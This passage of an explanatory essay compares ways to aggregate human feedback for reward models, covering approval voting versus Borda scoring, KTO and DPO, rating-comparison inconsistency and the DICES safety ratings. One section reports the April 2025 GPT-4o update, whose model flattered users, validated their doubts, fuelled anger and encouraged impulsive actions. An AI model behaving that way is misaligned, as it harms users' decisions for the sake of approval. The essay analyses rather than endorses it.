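With the bar at 9, every user approves only their favourite, so the labels reproduce the direct comparison exactly. With a very low or very high bar, the labels don't distinguish the answers.

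Approval voting picks the answer with the higher average grade when the bar is at 5 because the bar falls inside the minority's large gap and outside the majority's small one. The bar could just as easily fall inside a minority's small gap and outside a majority's large one. Suppose that 80% of users grade two answers 9 and 6, while 20% grade them 4 and 5. The first answer has a higher average, 8.0 against 5.8, and wins 80% of direct comparisons. But with the bar at 5, approval voting picks the second answer, because all users approve of it and only 80% approve of the first.

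### When bars vary from person to person

Variation in where people set the bar can make approval rates more informative. Suppose each user's bar is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, whatever their opinions. Someone who grades an answer 8 then approves it with probability 80%. An answer's expected approval rate is its average grade divided by ten, which gives 82% and 76% in the college-aid example and 80% and 58% in the second example. Approval voting now ranks the answers by average grade in both cases.

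This works only if people's grades are comparable and their bars are unrelated to their opinions. If the high-income users were also the strict ones, with a bar of 9, the informative answer would lose again.

Unsteady grades have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. If their bar were 70, the reply would be good the first time and bad the second. Annotators will rarely give a 0 to an output they usually grade far above their bar, but they will often switch between 0 and 1 on an output close to it. Across many such annotators, the approval rate therefore rises gradually with the typical grade instead of jumping at the bar.

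### Borda scores as average rank positions

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that shows what Borda scoring does with graded opinions. For one person and one output x, let F(x) be the share of outputs that the person values less than x, plus half the share that they value equally, counting x itself. Then

B(x) = average of F(x) over all people

F(x) is x's position in that person's ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the person ranks ten options without ties, F(x) is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 when x is first and 0.05 when x is last.

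With two levels, this reduces to approval voting. An approved output's position is always ½ above a rejected one's. This gap is the lead of m/2 points from the earlier proof, divided by m, the number of outputs.

The gap in position between two adjacent levels is half the combined share of outputs in those levels. With only two levels, the gap is always ½ because together they contain every output. With a third level, the gaps depend on how common each level is. If a person rates 10% of outputs great, 10% fine and 80% bad, moving from fine to great adds 0.10 and moving from bad to fine adds 0.45, however much the person loves great outputs.

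Rank positions also underweight extreme values when most outputs are about average and few are very good or very bad. If a person's values follow a normal distribution, raising an output from average to one standard deviation above average moves it past 34% of the others. Raising it from two standard deviations to three moves it past only about 2%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that rank positions therefore give too little weight to the low-income students who badly need the grant information, but that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

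### The gap depends on what lies between

In a comparison of just two answers, rank positions say nothing about how strongly anyone feels. Everyone gives their favourite ¾ and the other answer ¼, so the majority's mild preference counts as much per person as the minority's need. (This assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer, unlike the inconsistent annotators in the previous section.)

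With more answers to rank, Borda scoring can detect some of the difference. Suppose there are ten answers. The 80% rank the answer without grant information first and the informative one second, while the 20% rank the informative answer first and the other one last. Opinions about the remaining eight are too mixed for any of them to win. In ordinary Borda points, the informative answer gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2, and the one without grant information gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. The informative answer now wins, although 80% of users prefer the other one.

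The answer with grant information wins because the minority places eight answers between it and the answer without grant information, while the majority places none there, though four would be enough. If everyone ranked all eight below both answers, the one without grant information would win again. The choice of alternatives can therefore change how two answers rank when comparisons are graded, but not when they are based on complete good-or-bad labels. Whether pairwise training reflects some users' strong need for an answer depends partly on which other answers the developer sampled.

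### Approval and Borda results can be unrelated

In another constructed example, twelve annotators rank three outputs. Each approves either their favourite only or their top two:

| Annotators | Ranking | Approved with a high bar | Approved with a low bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Q, R, S | Q | Q, R |
| 4 | R, Q, S | R | R, Q |
| 5 | S, Q, R | S | S, Q |

| | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals with a high bar | 3 | 4 | 5 |
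| Approvals with a low bar | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Borda points from the rankings | 15 | 11 | 10 |

With a high bar, the approval order is the exact reverse of the Borda order. With a low bar, the two orders match.

The last row is the sum of the other two. In any full ranking, an output's Borda points equal its total approvals over every place where the bar could fall between the top and bottom of the ranking. An output ranked second out of ten gets 8 points, and it would be approved under 8 of the 9 possible bars. Borda scoring is therefore approval voting averaged over every possible bar, with each step in a person's ranking counted equally. Averaging over bars on the grading scale gives the average grade instead.

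Approval and positional results can diverge when annotators put their bars in different places. In *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory*, Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007) compare approval voting with any positional rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each place in the ranking, as Borda's does. Their ballots rank all the candidates and mark a cutoff below the approved ones. They prove that with three or more candidates, for any approval result and any positional result, some collection of ballots produces both.

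Their proof combines two groups of voters. One group approves only its favourites, and its ballots produce the chosen approval result. The other group approves its top two, with rankings chosen so that every output gets the same number of approvals but the positional scores still differ. For example, suppose three annotators rank the outputs QRS, QSR and RSQ, and each approves their top two. Every output gets two approvals, but under Borda's rule Q gets 4 points, R gets 3 and S gets 2. Adding enough trios like this, with the names swapped as needed, can produce any Borda order without affecting the approval order.

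The theorem allows fractional and even negative numbers of voters. This does not affect the order of the candidates, because adding the same number of every possible ballot and then scaling up to whole numbers leaves both orders unchanged.

The result shows what can happen, but not how often real annotators come close to it. Still, it means that a developer who has only labels can't work out how comparisons would have ranked the same outputs, and one who has only rankings can't work out the approval order.

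### Honest labels and strategic ones

Annotators who care about the result may lie to influence it, but approval voting gives them no reason to if their preferences are two-valued. Approving an output adds one to its count without changing any other count, so approving a bad output can only help it win, and rejecting a good one can only hurt its chances. *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* (Vorsatz, 2007) proves that approval voting is the only rule for such preferences that treats voters equally, treats options equally, never rewards misreporting, and responds to added support (strict monotonicity). Vorsatz describes this as extending Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about majority rule.

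Half-credit Borda scoring computed from complete labels has the same protection, because it picks the same winners. In the ideal case, someone whose labels go into pointwise training also does best by labelling honestly. Each label changes only its own output's reward, so honest labels maximise the share of the trained model's outputs that are acceptable.

Graded opinions give users more room to vote strategically. In the college-aid example with the bar at 5, the high-income users approve both answers and the informative one wins. Those who prefer the other answer can raise their bar to 9 and reject the informative one. If more than 20% of all users (a quarter of the high-income group) do this, the other answer wins. The low-income users can't counter this, because they already approve only the answer they want.

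It is hard to call users liars for raising their bar, because they never approve an answer while rejecting one they like better, and their opinions don't determine where "acceptable" should begin. A developer can limit users' freedom to choose the bar by defining it in the instructions, for example by asking whether an answer contains a factual error. That works less well for tone or general helpfulness.

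With full rankings, Borda scoring rewards more blatant misreporting, as in the earlier three-colour example. On the ten-answer slate, each high-income user who moves the informative answer from second place to last takes 8 points from it. It leads by an average of only 1 point per user, so 12.5% of users could make it lose. They would have to misreport their preferences by choosing responses they consider worse over the informative answer in comparisons.

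### Comparing the rules without fixing the ballot

Theorists usually study approval voting on yes-or-no ballots and Borda's rule on rankings, so it is hard to say which is better. In *A characterization of Approval Voting without the approval balloting assumption*, Ceron and Gonzalez (2019) describe a 2010 symposium in France where voting theorists voted on the best voting rule. All ranked approval voting above the ordinary one-vote method, but they disagreed about the other 16 rules.

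In the published version of that work, Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, let ballots take any form, including rankings, grades, and sets of approved candidates. They then ask which rules satisfy five conditions:

- Consistency: the same condition on combining two groups of voters as in the earlier theorems.
- Unbiasedness: the rule treats all voters and all candidates equally.
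- No single voter overrides: adding one voter can't remove every previous winner.
- Opposite opinions: any ballot can be cancelled by another, leaving all the candidates tied.
- Refinement: a voter whose ballot alone would elect several candidates could instead have cast one that elects any subset of them.

Only approval voting satisfies all five conditions. Borda's rule fails one, that no single voter can override the result. For example, if two annotators rank three outputs x, y, z and a third ranks them y, x, z, then output x wins by 5 points to 4. If a fourth annotator ranks them y, z, x, then y wins by 6 to 5. Under approval voting, one more ballot can reduce x's lead over y by at most one approval, so y can tie with x but can't overtake it.

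Any rule that meets the first three conditions must treat every ballot as a set of endorsed candidates and ignore all other information. Adding up grades fails the same condition as Borda's rule, for the same reason. For a developer with thousands of annotators, meeting these conditions seems to give up a lot. A single annotator can override the rest only when the leading outputs are almost tied, but a rule that prevents this must ignore the difference between adequate and excellent on every ballot.

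A developer who accepts the conditions can still collect grades. Ceron and Gonzalez give the example of voters who grade candidates from 0 to 10, with any grade above 6 counting as approval. They also cite experiments in which voters valued being able to express graded opinions even though the rule ignored the extra detail. Grades also let the developer change the approval threshold later to check whether the ranking depends on it.

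### Do people's ratings match their comparisons?

So far, ratings and comparisons have come from the same underlying opinions. In practice, the opinions people express can also depend on whether they are asked to rate or to compare. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Some workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and others compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the scores implied the same result as the comparison, and repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator.

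The two formats disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs for people and 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Grouping the results by type of disagreement makes the finding less dramatic:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Both pick the same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

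Most disagreements between the two formats involve a tie in one of them. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed on it about two-thirds of the time for people and slightly less often for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A coarse scale would be expected to produce some extra ties, and good-or-bad labels are coarser still. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so a good-or-bad cutoff there would have given both answers the same label in at least 60% of pairs.

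Even so, the match was weak. People's ratings and comparisons matched on 41% of pairs, and about 33% would have matched by chance if the two had been unrelated but had the same overall shares of ties and wins.

For the human data, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons comes from the format. Thirteen workers gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons, so differences between the two groups could look like differences between formats. People also disagreed within a format: one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and comparisons, which avoids the problem of using different people, but it was a weak judge by today's standards. In a small test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

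The format people used to evaluate answers also affected which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, with ties discarded, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained model. When people scored the answers separately, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 percentage points against 5 for the ratings-trained model.

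Later studies have had the same people use both formats. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, asked evaluators to score answers, complete a checklist for each and rank them. The three methods gave positively related orders, which matched more closely within one evaluator's judgments than between evaluators. This suggests that using separate workers made Bansal and colleagues' formats look less consistent than they are.

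The most controlled comparison is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brushwork. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared them directly, and on 28.7% when the researchers converted their scores into comparisons of the same pairs.

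The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored at 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Using the same cutoff score for every expert would therefore split their rankings at very different points, which is when approval and Borda orders can diverge most.

Greater agreement doesn't prove that comparisons are closer to what the experts really think. The experts always made the comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings, and they spent far longer on them, about 108 hours in total against 7 for the ratings. Zhao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgments from each format, but each comparison still involved looking at two paintings, for at least 10 seconds instead of 5.

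Newer AI judges still have this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checked whether models' scores for single answers matched their choices between pairs, and found widespread inconsistency in every model it tested, especially on harder questions. A developer can therefore get different rankings from the same judge depending on whether it is asked to label answers or compare them, even before choosing how to count the results.

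## What do experiments and deployed systems show?

No published study appears to have trained one reward model by approval voting and another by Borda scoring on the same good-or-bad ratings, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it compares training methods that turn out to apply the same voting rule, and some describes ratings that nobody has turned into rewards with both rules.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, but they collected the comparisons separately instead of deriving them from the ratings, and they used a seven-point scale instead of good-or-bad ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies when it helps to convert scores for single outputs into comparisons, and cites mixed earlier results. Comparisons worked better for mathematical reasoning and for ordering speech recordings by quality, but neither method was consistently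 better on Atari games. The scores in these studies were numbers on a scale, and in the mathematical work they came from a search procedure instead of people, so the results are of little use for understanding annotators who disagree.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces training penalties that imitate different voting rules. The Copeland penalty levels off once one output is clearly ahead of another, so a landslide counts for little more than a solid win. Another penalty imitates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. In tests on synthetic data, the penalties reproduced different rules. None of them imitates approval voting, but with complete good-or-bad ratings, majorities never form a cycle, so Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both give the same order as approval voting. The experiments matter when ratings are incomplete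 or have more than two levels.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts experts' ratings into comparisons. The researchers formed pairs from five hypotheses rated by the same scientist and fitted Bradley–Terry rewards. Because each comparison uses only one scientist's ratings, differences in strictness between scientists don't affect it. But the accuracy test covers only pairs in which one hypothesis was rated higher, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for giving very different rewards to two equally rated hypotheses.

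### Bradley–Terry training against ordinary classifiers

In the largest relevant experiment, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) compared Bradley–Terry training with ordinary binary classifiers in more than 12,000 runs. They reported it in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the ICLR conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

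The responses came from six language models, which were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts in each. Existing "golden" reward models served as the annotators. In each pair, the response with the higher golden reward was more likely to be picked as the winner when the gap between the two rewards was larger. The researchers changed how fast this probability rose with the gap to vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, and they varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000.

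The classifiers used the same comparisons as the Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the researchers labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, then trained the classifiers on each response separately. These labels look like good-or-bad ratings, but a terrible response gets a 1 if it beats a worse one.

With unlimited data, such a classifier gives each response the log-odds of its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. That chance is the response's Borda score. The table of K, L, M and N from the first section shows the difference between the two kinds of label:

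| Training method | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on good-or-bad ratings | 1.39 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1.39 |
| Classifier on winners and losers, half-credit ties | 0.85 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.85 |
| Bradley–Terry on the same comparisons | 0.65 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.65 |

Only the first row applies approval voting directly. Sun and colleagues compared the methods in the second and third rows, which both rank by Borda score in the ideal case. Their experiment therefore tests how well each learns a Borda ranking from limited data.

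One experiment used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much the golden reward improved. When about 30% of the labels were wrong, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and this held for every quantity of data tested. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

The classifiers' success on noisy data is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest that a classifier has an easier target because it learns only how often a response wins on average, while a Bradley–Terry model tries to predict the result against each opponent. Knowing the opponent helps when the labels are reliable, but it also gives the model more noise to fit. They offered this explanation after seeing the results. They also used one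 default configuration for each type of model, so tuning might change the size of the classifiers' lead or the point where it disappears.

The experiment doesn't directly test any condition of the equivalence. It had no ties and no annotators with conflicting values. The noise affects decisiveness, but the approval order could reverse only if some annotators were more decisive than others, and the experiment simulated only one. Picking the best of 500 also depends only on the order of the rewards, so the results don't show how the different gaps between rewards would affect ordinary policy training.

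### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing two responses to the same prompt, for all three kinds of model they tested.

To find out why, they generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked responses, which were similar in quality. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. The other dataset paired the best response with the worst, and comparisons across prompts made much less difference. Randomly chosen pairs had average reward gaps close to those of the similar pairs, so a developer who samples two responses at random will probably have the same problem.

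Part of the gain may come from how the researchers simulated mistakes. The simulated annotators were more accurate when the gap between two responses was larger, and responses to different prompts tend to be further apart. Human annotators might find it harder to compare a good recipe with a mediocre poem than to compare two recipes.

The result is mildly encouraging for good-or-bad ratings, because a developer can build comparisons across prompts from existing labels. But those comparisons are reliable only if people apply a similar standard to every prompt, which the simulated annotators were designed to do.

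### Learning from unpaired labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *KTO* that a language model can learn from good-or-bad labels without a separate reward model or preference pairs. They named the method Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

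KTO treats the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old probability as its reward, r(x). The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted. With equal weight on good and bad labels, the training procedure tries to raise

σ(c × (r(x) − z)) for each output labelled good, and

σ(c × (z − r(x))) for each output labelled bad

where c sets how quickly the benefit levels off. If the model raises the probability of good outputs in a crude way that also increases its overall drift, z rises too and cancels the gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what specifically makes an output good.

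The formula shows what happens when annotators disagree about one output. Suppose a share A of them approve it. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the average of the two expressions is

(1 − A) + (2A − 1) × σ(c × (r(x) − z))

With z held fixed, this increases with r(x) if more than half the annotators approve and decreases if fewer than half do. When training starts, every reward is 0, so how strongly KTO pushes each reward up or down depends only on 2A − 1, the share of approvals minus the share of rejections. KTO therefore at first ranks outputs as approval voting would, but it also has a cut-off at 50%. In the example table, it would raise the rewards of K and L and lower those of M and N. Giving good labels more weight than bad ones lowers the cut-off.

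Ethayarajh and colleagues compare KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons. They consider contradictory labels for two outputs, a and b, where a majority prefers a. They prove that if the majority is small and the original model strongly favours b, DPO's best policy still writes b more often than a. KTO's update raises the probability of a relative to b.

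For example, suppose 60% of people prefer a and the original model writes b twice as often. With β = 1 in the policy formula, DPO multiplies the odds of a over b by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The share of a rises from 33% to 43%, so b remains more common. DPO differs from KTO less than the theorem might suggest, because DPO also gives a the higher reward and makes it more likely than before, but the drift penalty limits the increase. If that penalty were half as strong, DPO would multiply the odds by 1.5² = 2.25, and a would reach 53%. With only two outputs, approval and Borda orders both follow the majority here, so the theorem isn't evidence for one rule over the other.

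KTO also reduces the influence of extreme cases, because once an output's reward is far above or below z, another label for it has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, but could also prevent it from learning what it needs to from hard ones. The training procedure cannot distinguish a sincere minority objection to a popular output from a mislabelled example. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO resolves contradictions in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

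### How well unpaired labels worked

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on language models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the Llama models, KTO alone did better than DPO alone, with statistically significant gaps at 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models, there was no significant difference. In another test, they trained a version of Mistral 7B on a public preference dataset and measured accuracy on four standard benchmarks:

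| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | KTO, one output per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1% | 30.9% | 30.7% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 44.1% | 52.6% | 49.9% |

Chatbot users usually judge one response at a time, so the tests most relevant to their ratings are those that train on one output per pair or prompt. When researchers kept only one output from each pair, which halved the data, KTO still clearly beat DPO on two benchmarks. On a different dataset, keeping one output per prompt removed 72% of the data. The resulting KTO model won 63% of its comparisons with reference answers, against 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

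Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived their labels from existing comparisons instead of collecting real good-or-bad ratings. They labelled each winner desirable and each loser undesirable, which they call a naive assumption made for simplicity. Dropping one output from each pair leaves the training data unpaired, but each remaining label still records whether its output won. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, a response's share of good labels is its win rate, which becomes its Borda score when opponents are drawn at random. The tests show that a method can learn from incomplete, unpaired labels, but not whether approval rates and Borda scores diverge when ratings are incomplete.

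Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for labels that are already good-or-bad. For comparisons, they expect DPO to work better when the data have little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better otherwise. Sun and colleagues' later simulations fit this pattern. The classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry training on noisy data and worse on clean data.

KTO has since become a common reference method. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to diffusion language models, and *SLIME* (2026) still describes it as matching or exceeding methods such as DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues, however, concluded that no single training penalty is best everywhere.

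### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, shows what can go wrong with good-or-bad ratings in a deployed product. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

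The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had found useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

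A different voting rule wouldn't have fixed ratings that favour agreeable replies. Suppose 80% of users would approve an honest reply and 90% would approve a flattering one. If every user rated both replies, approval voting and half-credit Borda scoring would both rank the flattering one first.

Part of the trouble is that a user can sincerely give a thumbs-up to a reply that leads to a bad decision a week later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The users who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, and neither approval voting nor Borda scoring can recover the opinions of users who never rate.

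The size of the reward gaps may have mattered more than the voting rule, because OpenAI combined several signals. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 0.5 higher than the flattering one, and the developer adds the thumbs signal at equal weight. Pointwise training with cross-entropy would put the flattering reply 0.81 ahead on the thumbs signal, enough to reverse the total. Half-credit comparisons would put it only 0.20 ahead, so the honest reply would still have the higher total. A developer could also keep the honest reply ahead by giving the pointwise signal less weight. OpenAI didn't explain how it converted clicks into rewards, so this example shows only how the choice could matter.

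OpenAI's checks before release had some of the same weaknesses as the reward. The company ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, and measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users in these tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

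Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data usually don't meet the condition that every annotator rates every output. But the episode doesn't test that condition, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that approval voting and Borda scoring would have ranked the replies differently.

### A complete table of real ratings

The DICES dataset comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the part called DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 people for low-quality work, which left 36,400 ratings from 104 people. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

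If a developer counts "unsure" as unsafe, the data form a complete table of good-or-bad ratings, so approval voting and half-credit Borda scoring must rank the 350 replies identically, however much the raters disagree. That guarantee no longer holds if "unsure" is treated as a middle level, because the ratings then have three levels. For a rater who used the three labels in the overall proportions, Borda scoring would place "unsure" 0.33 below "safe" and 0.20 above "unsafe", because the gap between adjacent levels grows with the number of replies in them. Scoring "unsure" as half an approval would put it exactly in the middle. With so few "unsure" ratings, the effect on the ranking would probably be small.

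The other part, DICES-990, doesn't meet the completeness condition because its 173 raters, from India and the United States, each rated only some of the 990 conversations. Differences in strictness could therefore affect the two rules differently.

Raters' strictness also depends on how the researchers built the label. They asked 16 detailed safety questions and counted a reply as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of them, so small differences in caution can add up. A rater with a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each question, independently, would call 15% of replies unsafe, while a rater with a 3% chance would call 39% unsafe.

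DICES-350 also includes a verdict from trust and safety experts on each conversation. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. They said "unsafe" where the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse in 4%, so they judged 26 percentage points more of the conversations unsafe. If the experts had ranked the conversations in the same order as the crowd and only set a higher bar, they would have judged unsafe every conversation that the crowd judged unsafe. A higher bar therefore can't explain the 4%, about 14 conversations. It could explain the other 30%, but those conversations may also include real disagreement about which replies are worse.

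### Why the raters disagreed

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied disagreements in DICES-350 by fitting a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels. A rule might predict "unsafe" whenever a user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert labels, which showed where each rater differed from the experts.

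Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Others had different ideas about what a safe reply requires. They objected when the chatbot avoided a harmful remark without challenging it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The safety policy didn't clearly settle whether either kind of reply was safe.

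Raters who judge the user's words instead of the assistant's can look strict, but correcting for strictness wouldn't fix their labels, because they are harsh only on conversations with a hostile user. When every rater rates every conversation, these mistakes affect approval voting and Borda scoring equally, and both rules produce the same ranking, which partly reflects how users behaved.

Groups also differed in how they judged a chatbot that responded kindly to a flat-earth believer and then changed the subject. Under the rules for Millennial raters, this was a fault, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues caution that such patterns don't show that age causes the difference and shouldn't be used to predict what an individual thinks. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) similarly reports that raters' gender, age and ethnicity help predict their safety ratings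 of AI-generated images.

Language models that replace human raters also disagree with each other. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

### What later studies did with the disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to rules fitted to the majority's labels. The rules can only make a reply count as unsafe, so this gives each group something like a partial veto. Approval voting and Borda scoring don't give a group that power, because enough approvals from other people can outweigh its objections.

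Taking a majority vote on each output is more common, but it can lose the approval order. If a developer replaces each output's ratings with one majority label before pointwise training, K and L in the example table both become 1, and M and N both become 0. An output with 51% approval gets the same label as one with 99%. Majority labels for comparisons between outputs keep the approval order when the ratings are complete, as Copeland's rule does.

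*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies majority labels on social-media posts marked as hateful or offensive. The results suggest that these labels make a model overconfident about the posts annotators dispute most. The paper proposes testing whether the same happens with DICES and with reward models, but its evidence covers only one dataset and one family of older language models. A two-to-one vote might also mean one person misread the post.

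*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) studies how rating scales and ways of handling disagreement, from requiring consensus to preserving the disagreement, change the behaviour of the trained language model. This is relevant to how much information a developer should keep before training, which is a separate choice from whether to count the same good-or-bad labels by approval or by Borda score.

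Safety raters may also have more than two levels of opinion. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures of how people use a graded scale of harm. The first is whether a rater's higher scores go with a higher chance that a reference group calls the item unsafe. The second is whether the rater's scores separate the items that the group calls unsafe from the rest. A rater who does well on the second but poorly on the first recognises the broad division, but their finer distinctions carry little information. Reducing that rater's scores to good or bad would lose little, but doing the same for someone who does well on both measures would discard information about severity. Direct comparisons could then produce a different order from approval voting.
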